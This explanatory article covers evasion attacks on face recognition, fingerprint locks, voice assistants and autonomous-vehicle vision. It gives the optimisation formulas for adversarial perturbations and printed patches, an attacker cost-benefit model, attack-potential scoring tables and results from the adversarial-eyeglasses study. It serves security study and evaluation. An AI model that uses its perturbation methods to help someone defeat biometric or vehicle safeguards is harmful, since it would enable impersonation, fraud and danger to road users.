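# Evasion attacks on face recognition, fingerprint locks, voice assistants and autonomous vehicles: how they work and why attackers choose these targets

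## What is an evasion attack, and how can one reach these systems?

An evasion attack gives a trained recognition system an input designed to make it reach a wrong decision. The attacker changes only what the system receives while in use, such as a face in front of a camera, a finger on a reader, a sound in a room or a sign beside a road, and not its code or training data. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) dates the first work in adversarial machine learning, the field that studies such attacks, to 2004, when researchers showed that a few chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a filter and still leave it readable. Before that, other researchers had fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers made of plastic-like material. The field drew wide attention from 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues found that deep neural networks, the models behind most modern image recognition,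 can misclassify a picture after changes too slight for a person to notice.

### From sensor to action

Face verification, which checks whether two images show the same person, is a convenient example because its steps are easy to separate. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a detector finds the face in the camera image and an alignment step moves the eyes and other landmarks to standard positions. A neural network then turns the face into a feature vector, a list of numbers that should stay nearly the same for one person and differ between people. Matching software compares this vector with the one stored when the user enrolled and produces a similarity score. If the score exceeds a threshold that the operator chose in advance, then, for example, a phone unlocks, a gate opens or a bank accepts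 the customer.

Aligning the face image before recognition raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known face model, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removed about two-thirds of its errors. An attacker can therefore impair recognition by disturbing detection or alignment, before the network computes anything about identity.

Fingerprint locks work the same way, using ridges instead of faces. A speech recogniser scores words, and a car's camera system scores kinds of object. Neither compares a person with a record, but their scores also lead to actions, often with no human involved.

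An outsider can interfere with this chain in several places. The terms for attacks at the sensor come from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 1* (2023), the first part of the 30107 series, defines a presentation attack as a presentation to the capture equipment "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system". The sensor works properly but captures something false, which the standard calls a presentation attack instrument. Examples include masks, cast fingers, surgically or otherwise altered fingerprints, and the body parts of the dead. Presentation attack detection automatically distinguishes these attacks from genuine presentations. One family of detection methods, liveness detection, looks for signs of life such as a pulse or the iris's reaction to light. These terms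 all belong to biometrics, but the counterpart for a vehicle is a real object with an altered surface, such as a traffic sign with a printed patch on it.

An injection attack bypasses the sensor. The European Committee for Standardization, in *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), describes it as replacing the user's original sample with another before feature extraction begins. Remote identity checks made this route available because they capture the sample in an app or web browser, on a device the attacker may own. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics, cited in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* (2026), warn that presentation attacks are mostly manual, whereas someone who can inject false data into a system once can do it again at volume. The terminology for injection attacks is newer, and the planned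 international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection*, is still a working draft.

Sensor spoofing means sending light, sound or radio signals to a sensor so that it reports something that is not there or misses something that is. The line between spoofing a sensor and altering an object is not sharp, because some attacks add light but leave the object's surface unchanged. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes using infrared light, which people cannot see but many cameras record, to change how a model classifies a traffic sign. *VIPA* (2026) uses a projector to cast a pattern onto the scene.

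Evasion differs from poisoning and from ordinary hacking. The standard reference is the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), currently Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Machine Learning*. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. In poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training samples, or tampers with the model itself, during training, and the finished system carries the fault. Evasion happens after training and leaves the model unchanged. NIST classes it as an integrity violation, meaning that the system keeps running but gives the answer the attacker wants. The other two goals in the taxonomy are availability breakdown, where legitimate users lose the service, and privacy compromise, where information leaks out. The taxonomy leaves break-ins on the computers that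 host a model to conventional cybersecurity. An intruder who rewrites the software so that it always reports a match, for example, is not carrying out an evasion attack, because the recogniser itself has not been fooled.

Injection is close to that line, since the attacker tampers with a data channel, but it counts as evasion here because the model must still accept the false sample. Face morphing is also hard to classify. A morph blends two people's faces into one photograph, which an applicant submits at enrolment so that both people match it later. This corrupts the record on file but does not affect the model's training, and the 30107 series does not cover morphing.

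### Finding the input by calculation

Many false inputs are plain fakes: a photograph, a mask, a recording. Others come from optimisation against a model, and the change that results is an adversarial perturbation. Let x be the original input, say a photograph as a list of pixel values, and let d be the change the attacker adds. In a common form the problem is:

maximise over d: log P(target | x + d), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

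P(target | x + d) is the probability that the model gives to the attacker's chosen answer for the changed input. The logarithm makes the calculation easier without changing which d is best. ‖d‖ measures the size of the change, and ε caps it. An attacker who will settle for any wrong answer minimises the probability of the right one instead. Szegedy's original version reverses the problem and looks for the smallest d that produces the target. With a sticker or a pair of spectacle frames, the limit is more on where the change can go than on its size, so d may be large inside the patch but must be zero everywhere else.

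*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical digital example. A model recognises a picture of a robin with 98.23% confidence. Changing each pixel's brightness by at most 4 steps on a 255-step scale, too little for a person to see, makes the same model put the picture in a wrong category.

The attacker finds d using the gradient. For an image, this is a list with one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the target's score rises as that value increases. Developers use gradients during training to adjust the model's internal weights, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture instead. The attacker moves every pixel slightly in the direction its entry indicates, then computes the gradient again and repeats the process, trimming d whenever it exceeds the cap. Because a picture has many thousands of pixels, individually invisible changes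 can add up to a large change in the score.

An attacker can compute a gradient directly only with the model's architecture and weights, which is called the white-box setting. Companies seldom publish the internals of commercial face systems, as Kilany and Mahfouz point out, and white-box experiments mainly serve to measure the worst case. Black-box attackers have only the access of an ordinary user, and NIST describes two ways to use it. If the system returns a confidence score, the attacker makes small changes to the input and estimates the gradient from how the score changes. If it returns only a final answer, the attacker can start from an input that already gets the desired answer and move along the boundary where the answer changes, keeping only the steps that still get the desired one. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues, which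 is feasible against a cloud service that answers any customer but not against a phone that demands a passcode after a few failures.

A transfer attack needs few or no queries to the target. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, carries out a white-box attack on it, and tries the resulting input on the real target. This can work because models trained for the same task tend to learn overlapping decision boundaries. The success rate depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute is, and the attacker cannot be sure of either beforehand. In a gray-box attack, which falls between the white-box and black-box cases, the attacker has partial knowledge of the target, such as its architecture but not its weights.

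The term "black-box" can exaggerate an attacker's ignorance. Biggio and Roli observe that even an attacker with no inside information knows what task the system performs, and so roughly what data it was trained on and which features it can use. Someone standing at a face-recognition gate, for example, knows that the system takes pixels as input and was trained on faces.

### From a file to a physical object

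The formula above assumes that the model receives exactly x + d, which nobody can guarantee with a physical object. The printer shifts the colours, the camera adds noise, the wearer turns their head, and the sign grows in the frame as the car approaches. *VIPA* notes that real capture easily erases subtle perturbations. Early results were mixed for this reason. Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016 that printed adversarial images still worked when photographed with a phone almost straight on, while other groups found that small shifts in viewpoint removed the effect. At the time, it was reasonable to conclude that deployed systems faced little danger.

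Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, supplied what became the standard answer, expectation over transformation. The attacker stops optimising the result for one image and optimises the average result over many altered versions of it:

maximise over d: average over T of [ log P(target | T(x + d)) − λ · distance( T(x + d), T(x) ) ]

T is a random transformation, such as a rotation, rescaling, shift, brightness change or added noise. For a solid object, T renders a surface pattern from a random viewpoint under random light. The second term penalises visible change, and λ sets how heavily. In practice, the program draws a fresh batch of transformations at each step and follows the average gradient.

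The group first tested the method on 1,000 flat images with randomly chosen targets. On average, the model gave the target answer in 96.4% of random transformations. For 200 simulated solid objects the average was 83.4%, with some objects far below it. The group then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. The model classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, as something else wrong in 16 and as a turtle in 2. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59, as something else wrong in 31 and correctly in 10. The wider the range of conditions the attack has to work in, the larger the change to the object has to be, which makes it easier to notice.

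The usual method is still expectation over transformation, which optimizes an attack's average performance across a set of transformations. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* averages over changes in distance, brightness and perspective, with perspective varying by up to 35 degrees either way. But the average covers only the transformations the attacker included, and an attack with a high average can still fail across whole ranges of conditions. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested printed traffic signs and found that the success rate fell as the camera moved away, though the A4 prints were much smaller than real signs.

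Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, studied this problem more systematically by rebuilding real scenes from photographs as three-dimensional computer models, fixing an adversarial patch in each, and viewing it from many angles and distances. They measured each patch's "operational envelope", the set of conditions under which it works. Patches that succeeded from the view they were optimised for often failed outside a narrow envelope. They also compared their reconstructions with the common shortcut of pasting a patch onto a flat image and distorting the result. Across seven scenes, success rates in the reconstructions agreed with those in real photographs at 99.30%, compared with 93.54% for the shortcut. The gap was wider from close up and at a slant, where the shortcut predicted high success but the real patch almost never worked. Older physical results that rely on flat-image simulation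 therefore deserve some suspicion, particularly for cars, which pass a sign at changing angles.

### Thresholds, errors and success rates

An attacker may want a biometric system to accept them as a specific other person (impersonation) or to fail to recognize them (dodging). ISO/IEC calls these attackers biometric impostors and biometric concealers, respectively. Impersonation is generally harder because the attacker must closely resemble one specific record, while a dodger only has to stop resembling their own. Similarly, some road-sign attacks make the system misread a sign in a way the attacker chose, and others stop the detector from finding the sign.

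Raising the match threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier. If a face system scores similarity from 0 to 1 and its operator raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7, fewer strangers pass, so the false match rate falls, but more legitimate users fail, so the false reject rate rises. A strict threshold suits a phone lock, since a rejected owner can type a passcode, but not a watchlist camera at a border, where a failed match may be a person on the list. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023) mentions a more unusual case, in which an owner is forced to unlock a device and hopes to be rejected.

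Presentation attack detection makes two kinds of error. ISO/IEC calls the share of attacks that it passes as genuine the attack presentation classification error rate, and the share of honest attempts that it flags as attacks the bona fide presentation classification error rate. An impostor has to get past both this check and the face or fingerprint comparison, so the impostor attack presentation accept rate is the share of attempts with one type of instrument that the whole system accepts. A device that rejected everybody would score perfectly on that measure. The 2023 edition added a measure on which such a device would score badly, the sum of the accept rate for attacks and the false reject rate for honest users at the same threshold.

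The false match rate measures how often a system confuses different people who honestly present their own faces or fingers, not how well it detects fakes. A system with one false match in a million may still accept a good mask. A single success rate for attacks can also hide a serious weakness. ISO/IEC gives the example of two systems that face ten types of fake. The first detects 90% of all attempts, catching every attempt with nine of the types and none with the tenth. The second detects 85% of attempts with each type. An attacker who learns which type the first system misses can get past it every time, so that system is less secure despite its better average, unless something else keeps that fake out. Results also depend on the tester, because a more skilled maker of fakes may get a much higher success rate from the same material. ISO/IEC warns that another laboratory may not reproduce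 the figure.

Success rates can also have different denominators. Guo and colleagues divide the number of successful adversarial examples by the number tried. The turtle's 82% is a share of photographs of one object, so it doesn't measure what share of such objects would work. A rate is informative only when reported with the system and its threshold, the kind of input, the attacker's knowledge, the number of tries and the physical conditions.

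### What the four systems share

Face recognition, fingerprint locks, voice assistants and autonomous vehicles all have a sensor that strangers can reach. Anyone who picks up a phone can touch its fingerprint reader. A voice assistant's microphone picks up any voice or loudspeaker in the room, and a car's cameras record street signs that anyone can cover or paint. In a remote face check, the stranger may even own the camera. A program then makes a decision from the sensor's input, often within a second or two and unsupervised, that releases something valuable, such as money or private data, or moves a vehicle. Software that sorts holiday photographs can have the same mathematical weakness, but an attacker gains almost nothing from a wrong label.

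## How does an attacker weigh cost against reward?

Economists usually treat crime as a choice like any other. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published as an article in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Expected utility is the average of how much the person values each possible outcome, weighted by its probability. In this account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs. The same reasoning gives a simple formula for an evasion attack.

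### Expected profit from one target

Suppose that a success is worth V to the attacker, which may be much less than the victim loses. Only some targets give way, so the expected income from one target is P·V, where P is the chance of succeeding against it at all. From this the attacker subtracts three costs:

expected profit per target = P·V − F/N − c·m − q·L

F is the cost of developing the method, such as buying equipment, learning the technique or finding a fake that the sensor accepts. The attacker pays F once and spreads it over the N targets attacked with that method. Each attempt costs c, perhaps for materials or an hour of work, and m is the expected number of attempts per target. The last term is the chance of being caught, q, times the loss if caught, L.

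P and m both depend on how many tries the system allows. If each try succeeds independently with chance p, it fails with chance 1 − p, and all n tries fail with chance (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

An attacker who stops at the first success makes m = P/p attempts on average. The reason is that m attempts bring m·p successes on average, while one target can yield at most one success, with chance P, so m·p must equal P. Putting this into the formula simplifies it:

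P·V − c·m = P·(V − c/p)

The average amount spent on attempts for each success is c/p. If V is smaller than c/p, each additional target adds to the loss. If V is larger, each target earns more than it costs, and the attacker needs enough targets to recover F.

Suppose p = 0.02, n = 5, V = €2,000, c = €5 and F = €5,000 (invented figures), and ignore punishment for now. P is then about 9.6% and m about 4.8, so each target brings in €192 on average and costs €24 in attempts, which leaves €168. After subtracting F, an attacker with one target loses about €4,830 on average. The method breaks even at about 30 targets and earns about €11,800 over 100 targets and €163,000 over 1,000, although it fails against about nine targets in ten. The table shows the effect of changing the number of tries and the value of a success, one at a time.

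| Invented example | Success per target (P) | Margin per target before F | Targets needed to recover F |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9.6% | €168 | 30 |
| 1 try instead of 5 | 2.0% | €35 | 143 |
| 20 tries | 33.2% | €582 | 9 |
| No limit on tries | 100% | €1,750 | 3 |
| Success worth €200 | 9.6% | −€5 | never |
| Success worth €500 | 9.6% | €24 | 209 |
| Success worth €20,000 | 9.6% | €1,898 | 3 |

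A weak attack can therefore pay well if the attacker can repeat it and spread its cost over many targets. An attacker with only one target would need a success to be worth about €52,300 to recover the whole €5,000.

Assuming that tries are independent often overstates the attacker's chances. A fake finger that fails once on a reader may fail every time, because the material is wrong for that sensor. Suppose that 2% of targets always accept the fake and the other 98% never do. Five tries then succeed no more often than one, so P stays at 2%, and an attacker who still uses all five needs 325 targets to break even. Real attacks probably fall between this case and full independence.

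An attacker can even make up for a lack of skill by trying many times. In *On security evaluation of fingerprint recognition systems*, Henniger, Scheuermann and Kniess consider an impostor who makes no fake but presents a real finger under other people's names. If the system wrongly accepts an impostor 5 times in 10,000 within the permitted number of tries, the impostor must try to pass as 5,990 different people to have a 95% chance of at least one acceptance. They think that risk may be tolerable where each user must also present a smart card, since stealing thousands of cards is hard. Without a card or some other obstacle, the only protection is the time needed to make 5,990 attempts.

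Once someone has developed an adversarial pattern that works for many people, others can reuse it for little more than the cost of printing. *Adversarial Machine Learning: Curiosity, Benefit, or Threat?*, a set of lecture slides by Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Lujo Bauer, describes spectacle frames with a pattern that makes a face recogniser fail to identify the wearer. Bauer's group optimised the pattern on photographs of many people instead of one. Against one model, a single design let more than half of the people tested avoid recognition, and a set of five designs worked for more than 85%.

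### Punishment and the attacker's alternatives

In the invented example with 100 targets, the attacker makes about €118 per target before accounting for punishment. If being caught would cost €50,000, a chance of capture (q) above roughly 0.24% per target wipes out the profit. Over 100 targets, that adds up to about a 21% chance of being caught at some point. q may also rise as the attacks continue, because investigators can link similar cases.

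An economics textbook from Macmillan calculates the expected punishment for car theft in Minnesota. It values 27 months in prison at $81,000 of lost income and multiplies this by a combined probability of about 19% to get $15,479, so a car worth $20,000 would be tempting. Many people would lose far more than $81,000, through separation from family or trouble finding work afterwards, while others have little to lose. Two attackers with the same equipment and target can therefore make opposite decisions.

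Becker's own version is more general, because it uses utility in place of money. With the letters used here, and Y for the income from the offence:

expected utility = q·U(Y − L) + (1 − q)·U(Y)

If the offender values each extra euro equally, this reduces to Y − q·L, the form in the profit formula. Otherwise, the chance of capture and the size of the penalty have different effects. If the police double the chance of capture and the courts halve the penalty, q·L stays the same, but the change deters people who like risk and encourages people who dislike it. Becker notes that judges commonly believe offenders respond more to the probability of punishment than to its severity, and that this implies offenders like risk. The early studies he cites, of seven serious crimes in American states, usually found the same pattern. It is unknown whether the pattern holds for people who attack biometric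 systems.

Becker's condition also requires more than a profit, because the offence has to beat the offender's other options. An attacker who could earn €200 elsewhere in the time that one target takes has no reason to accept €168. Those options include other crimes, and Becker cites evidence that offenders switch between offences as the risks and penalties change.

Becker says the theory does not assume that criminals have perfect knowledge or are capable of "lightning-fast calculation". A more serious objection is that people's choices under risk often depart from expected utility, for instance when they overweight a small chance of a large gain. The formula is more reliable for showing whether a change encourages or discourages crime than for predicting what a given person will do.

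### One success or every success

The calculation so far assumes that the attacker needs to succeed only once per target. This is true of a thief with a stolen phone, whose overall chance of opening it rises with each try. But someone who wants to stay unrecognised has to succeed every time a camera captures a usable image. If each of k independent images has chance s of failing to identify the person, the chance of staying unrecognised throughout is s^k, which falls as k grows.

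Bauer compares a laptop that logs its owner in by face with a political protest under camera surveillance. If an attack deceives the recogniser in 90% of video frames, he puts its success at 100% for the laptop and 0% for the protest. He calls his conclusion about the protest "unhappy speculation", but arithmetic supports it. If frames are independent, an attacker at the laptop has a 99.9% chance of deceiving the recogniser at least once in three frames. A protester has about a 4% chance of deceiving it in all of 30 frames, and a 0.003% chance in all of 100. Even a disguise that worked in 99.9% of frames would have only a 37% chance of working in all of 1,000.

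Both of Bauer's figures are idealised. To open the laptop, the thief must be recognised as its owner, so a frame matched to anyone else is no use. Successive frames of a protester are similar, so failures cluster and the true chance of escaping is higher than s^k. The operator may also ignore a single weak match. But the protester may learn of a failure only when the police call, whereas the thief sees at once whether an attempt worked and can adjust. The police can also keep the footage and run a newer model on it, so the disguise may have to deceive a system that did not exist when the protester chose it.

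An attack that succeeds 90% of the time can therefore be a serious threat to a login but useless for protecting privacy. An altered road sign falls between these cases because the car must misread it in enough successive frames to change how the car drives, which may be far fewer than all of them.

### What the attacker is free to do

The effort an attack takes also depends on what the attacker's input has to look like. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues at Google Brain and Princeton University sort attackers by their goal, their knowledge of the model, the inputs they can use, and whether they or the defender moves first. The paper criticises research on defences. Well over fifty earlier papers had assumed an attacker who is given a random image and may change it only very slightly, and Gilmer and colleagues questioned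 whether any real attacker would accept those limits.

Gilmer and colleagues describe five levels of freedom an attacker can have. A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything, because nobody is watching. A spammer can write any message that still delivers the advertisement. People banned from a building can wear any disguise, as long as the guards see an ordinary, mostly uncovered face. Someone who pirates a boxing match has less freedom, since the stream must still show that match, but the viewers are on the pirate's side and will tolerate odd cropping. The strictest rule, used in the defence papers, is that nobody can tell the altered input from the original. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system where an attacker would need to meet this rule and found no compelling example.

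An attacker can face different constraints on the same target. In one scenario, a voicemail or television advertisement contains a hidden command for a voice assistant. The sound has to seem innocent only if someone is in the room and the assistant does not confirm the order aloud. In an empty house, the attacker can play any sound that works. Each extra requirement shrinks the set of usable inputs, which raises F or c or lowers p.

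The order of moves affects N. If the attacker's method does not depend on the particular model, each use leaves the defender a sample, and the defender can train a new model on those samples, which limits how long the method works. An attacker who can study each new model before responding is in a much better position, and most defence papers assume this kind of attacker.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker invests nothing and submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model makes one of its normal mistakes. Any system with an error rate above zero is open to it. In a small experiment, they tested a model of handwritten digits that its designers had trained to resist slight changes. They drew a line at a random angle across each picture, leaving the digit legible. This required no access to the model's internals and produced an error after a median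 of 6 queries. Digit recognition is a toy problem, and a bank would not allow such free access, but the result shows that F can be close to zero. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a commentary on the paper, concludes that developers should first prepare for "an army of internet trolls trying all sorts of stupid things".

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with part of this in the text. He argued that the total number of a model's errors matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them reliably and use them against other models. Errors caused by calculated perturbations may be very rare and still be dangerous, because attackers can produce them on demand with a known procedure. In the profit formula, reliability raises p and transfer to other models raises N.

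### How evaluators score the effort

Security laboratories have to judge attack costs without knowing the attacker. Many use the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of information technology products. Its manual for evaluators, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), calls the effort behind an attack its "attack potential" and derives it from five factors:

- the time needed to find and carry out the attack, from less than a day to more than six months;
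- technical expertise, from a layman to experts in several fields;
- knowledge of the product, from public information to secrets that a few individuals hold;
- the window of opportunity, meaning how long the attacker needs access and how many samples of the product;
- equipment, from ordinary tools to purpose-built ones.

The factors can partly replace each other, as when better equipment saves time. The evaluator gives each factor points and adds them up. According to the manual, the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a given technology.

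Henniger and colleagues applied an older version of this scale to fingerprint systems. Up to 9 points counted as basic, 10 to 13 as enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 as moderate and 20 to 24 as high. Their scores are estimates, and they called for further study of several of them.

| Step or attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain a usable print that the victim left behind | 0 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 14 (moderate) |
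| Make a fake finger from an image of a print | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 (basic) |
| Get past liveness detection | 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 22 (high) |
| Find a person whose real finger matches by chance | 13–19 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 14–20 (moderate to high) |

They combined the scores in an attack tree, a diagram that breaks the attacker's goal into smaller ones. An attack that needs several steps gets the score of its hardest step, and a system that can be attacked in several ways gets the score of the easiest attack. A fake finger requires all of the first three steps, so it rates as high if the reader has effective liveness detection and as moderate if it has none. Even with excellent liveness detection, a reader is only as secure as the easiest remaining attack allows, which on these figures could be the chance match.

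Scoring the whole attack by its hardest step probably understates the effort, since the attacker has to complete all three steps. A single total also doesn't show whether the effort is needed once or for every use. Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), European guidance for evaluators, therefore scores identifying an attack separately from exploiting it. These two scores correspond roughly to F and c, and they can differ greatly once somebody has published a script. The final rating still adds them together. Scales also vary between schemes, so their totals are not comparable. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), for example, starts the high band for smart cards at 31 points.

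ISO/IEC's working draft of *Biometric data injection attack detection* applies the two-phase method to false data fed in behind the sensor. It adds points for human supervision and for the difficulty of obtaining the victim's biometric data, and its access score accounts for limits on the number of tries. The total doesn't show how the effort is split between developing an attack and repeating it. Under the draft's tables, a hypothetical attack that takes an expert up to 25 days and some specialised equipment to develop, but that a layperson can then repeat in under an hour, gets 13 points. So does one that takes less than a day to discover but more than 25 days of skilled work for each use. Both rate as "basic", although only the first suits an attacker with a thousand targets.

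### Does a high reward attract attackers by itself?

Attackers may go wherever a wrong decision is worth most, or they may choose the easiest route to whatever they want. An attack potential rating cannot show which is true, because motivation is not one of the five factors it scores. The Common Criteria manual discusses motivation separately, where it can refer to the likelihood of an attack, the value of the asset or the resources that an attacker is willing to commit. According to the manual, valuable assets are more likely to draw attacks, but it is difficult to derive a probability from motivation except at the extremes.

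The profit formula separates the two claims. If access to an account is worth €2,000 to a thief, V is €2,000 whether the thief uses a mask, a stolen password or a phone call that persuades the owner to hand over a code. V can therefore explain why the thief wants the account, but the choice of a mask over the other methods depends on P and on the costs.

Gilmer and colleagues apply this reasoning to several common examples from the research literature. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign could calculate a subtle pattern of stickers, but this takes expertise and may fail on the real car. Covering the sign with a bag or knocking it over needs no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. A driver who wants to avoid camera fines gains little from an adversarial number plate, because a person may review the photograph, while mud hides the number from both the person and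 the software. At a gate with a guard, a good prosthetic disguise is better than patterned spectacles that fool only the computer. These arguments concern what a sensible attacker would do, and the paper has no data on how often real attackers choose each method. They are consistent with Becker's evidence that offenders switch between crimes.

The argument holds only if the easier attack brings the same reward. A fallen sign is conspicuous, and the highway authority will soon put it back up. The sign is also missing for every driver, and Gilmer and colleagues note that designers of autonomous cars have to plan for missing signs anyway. An attacker who wants one make of car to misread a speed limit for weeks can't achieve that by knocking the sign down. Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack may last longer and be easier to deny. In the calculation, a longer-lasting attack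 has a larger N, and one that is easier to deny has a smaller q.

The cheapest method for one target may also be a poor choice for many. Suppose the earlier invented attack, with p = 0.02, is a simple trick with no development cost, while a refined version costs €20,000 to develop and succeeds in 20% of tries. With the same five tries, €5 per attempt and €2,000 per success, the simple trick earns €168 per target on average, and the refined version earns €1,328 before development costs. The simple trick is more profitable for up to 17 targets, and the refined version is more profitable for 18 or more.

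The view that attackers choose the easiest route therefore explains their choices better, provided that "easiest" accounts for reuse, reliability and the risk of capture as well as the price of materials. A high reward makes a system worth attacking by some method. It favours evasion specifically when easier methods are blocked or bring a smaller reward, or when the recogniser repeats the same mistake often enough to justify the research.

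### Rewards other than money

Becker defines income from an offence as "monetary plus psychic", so V can include anything the attacker values, but it is hard to measure. Common Criteria's manual likewise treats the value of assets as subjective, whether measured "monetarily or otherwise". Even when V has no price, the other terms of the formula distinguish one motive from another.

For someone who seeks privacy, V is a harm avoided, such as arrest, dismissal or being placed on a list. V may be enormous, but the person avoids the harm only if the evasion works in every image, and whoever runs the cameras controls the number of images. Where wearing a disguise is legal, q·L may be close to zero, which explains why people may still try methods that offer little protection.

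Espionage usually targets one particular person or building. N is then close to 1, so the attacker cannot spread F over other victims, and V has to cover the whole cost. The ISO/IEC draft rates an attack "not practical" if it is beyond an ordinary attacker's reach, even if an intelligence agency or a terrorist group might manage it. An attack can get this rating because the equipment costs too much compared with the possible gain. The rating therefore depends on V as well as on engineering, and an attack that is impractical against a shop's time clock might be practical against a ministry.

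A saboteur often has an easier technical task, because many different errors will do. Bauer mentions making a wanted person "appear" in many places at once, so that the police waste time on false sightings. Each false match adds to the confusion, and a failed attempt does the saboteur little harm. If the aim is to injure people, L is much larger, and the saboteur could instead use a physical method, such as removing a sign.

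Attackers who want publicity need the least reliability. A prankster or a security researcher who wants to show that a product can fail needs only one success on video, can make hundreds of attempts in private, and faces almost no penalty when using their own device. Their V comes from attention, which is greatest for the first demonstration and falls with each repetition, whereas a thief earns as much from the hundredth phone as from the first. A filmed success shows that p is above zero on that device, but a thief also needs to know how many attempts it took and whether the method works on a stranger's phone.

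## How can a changed appearance deceive face recognition?

To compare two faces, a recogniser compares their feature vectors. Each vector is typically a few hundred numbers long, and it helps to picture it as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. During training, developers adjust the network until the arrows for one person's photographs point in nearly the same direction and the arrows for different people point in different ones. The usual measure of closeness, cosine similarity, depends only on the angle between two arrows. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, write it as:

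J(a, b) = ⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ / (‖f(a)‖ · ‖f(b)‖)

Here f(a) is the vector for photograph a. The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. For example, the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and have a similarity of 0. The software reports a match when J exceeds a threshold δ.

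Real photographs of the same person score well below 1. In *Adversarial Mask*, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) measured an average score of 0.73 between people's ordinary photographs and their records, using ArcFace, an open model that many researchers attack. Adding a plain blue surgical mask to the photographs cut the average to 0.40. When the records also included masked photographs, the average with blue masks was 0.55. An ordinary object can therefore remove much of the margin above the threshold, even when nobody has optimised it to deceive the model.

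The two kinds of attack are easy to write in these terms. If x* is the attacker's changed appearance, then:

- dodging: minimise J(x*, own record), until it falls below δ
- impersonation: maximise J(x*, target's record), until it rises above δ

When the software searches many records, it first picks the one most similar to the face and then applies the threshold. A dodger therefore also succeeds if somebody else's record is the most similar.

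### The printed glasses

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula, Bauer and colleagues tried to deceive face recognition with something a person could wear without attracting attention. They also wanted the wearer to be able to blame any failure of the system on chance.

The researchers first changed every pixel of the face in image files. This always worked, with an average change of 1.7 brightness steps per pixel. But when they printed and scanned such a pattern, the average error was 22.9 steps per pixel, so printing would have hidden the changes the attack relied on. They therefore limited the pattern to spectacle frames covering about 6.5% of the image, where the changes could be large.

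The models in this experiment gave a probability for each person they knew, so the objective used a loss, which is low when the model gives the chosen person a high probability. For impersonation, the group solved:

minimise over r: [ sum over x in X of loss(x + r, target) ] + κ₁·TV(r) + κ₂·NPS(r)

The pattern on the frames is r, and X is a set of photographs of the wearer. Using many photographs makes the pattern work across small changes of pose and expression. Expectation over transformation later generalised this idea. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Keeping it low makes the pattern smooth, so it looks more natural and a camera captures it better. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours the printer cannot produce. For each pixel, it multiplies together the distances between that pixel's colour and every colour in a printable set,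 so a printable colour scores zero. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight the two penalties. A dodger replaces the first term with the negative of the loss for their own identity.

Three of the researchers wore the printed eyeglass frames, which cost about $0.22 a pair to print. They attacked two models whose internals they knew, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. They took 30 to 50 photographs per session in a room without outside windows, with the wearer at a fixed distance from the camera, keeping a neutral expression and changing pose slightly.

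| Model | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation target | Target ranked first | Target also above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | B | 97.22% | wearer C | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | C | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
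| 143 people | C | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The last column assumes an operator who rejects any answer below a set probability. Two of the six impersonations then failed in every photograph. Without that rule, a 16% success rate would give an attacker about a 58% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries. In the dodging test, wearer C's first frames never deceived the smaller model, probably because he was the only one of the five lab members in its training data who wore glasses. He reached 80% only with frames covering 10% of the image.

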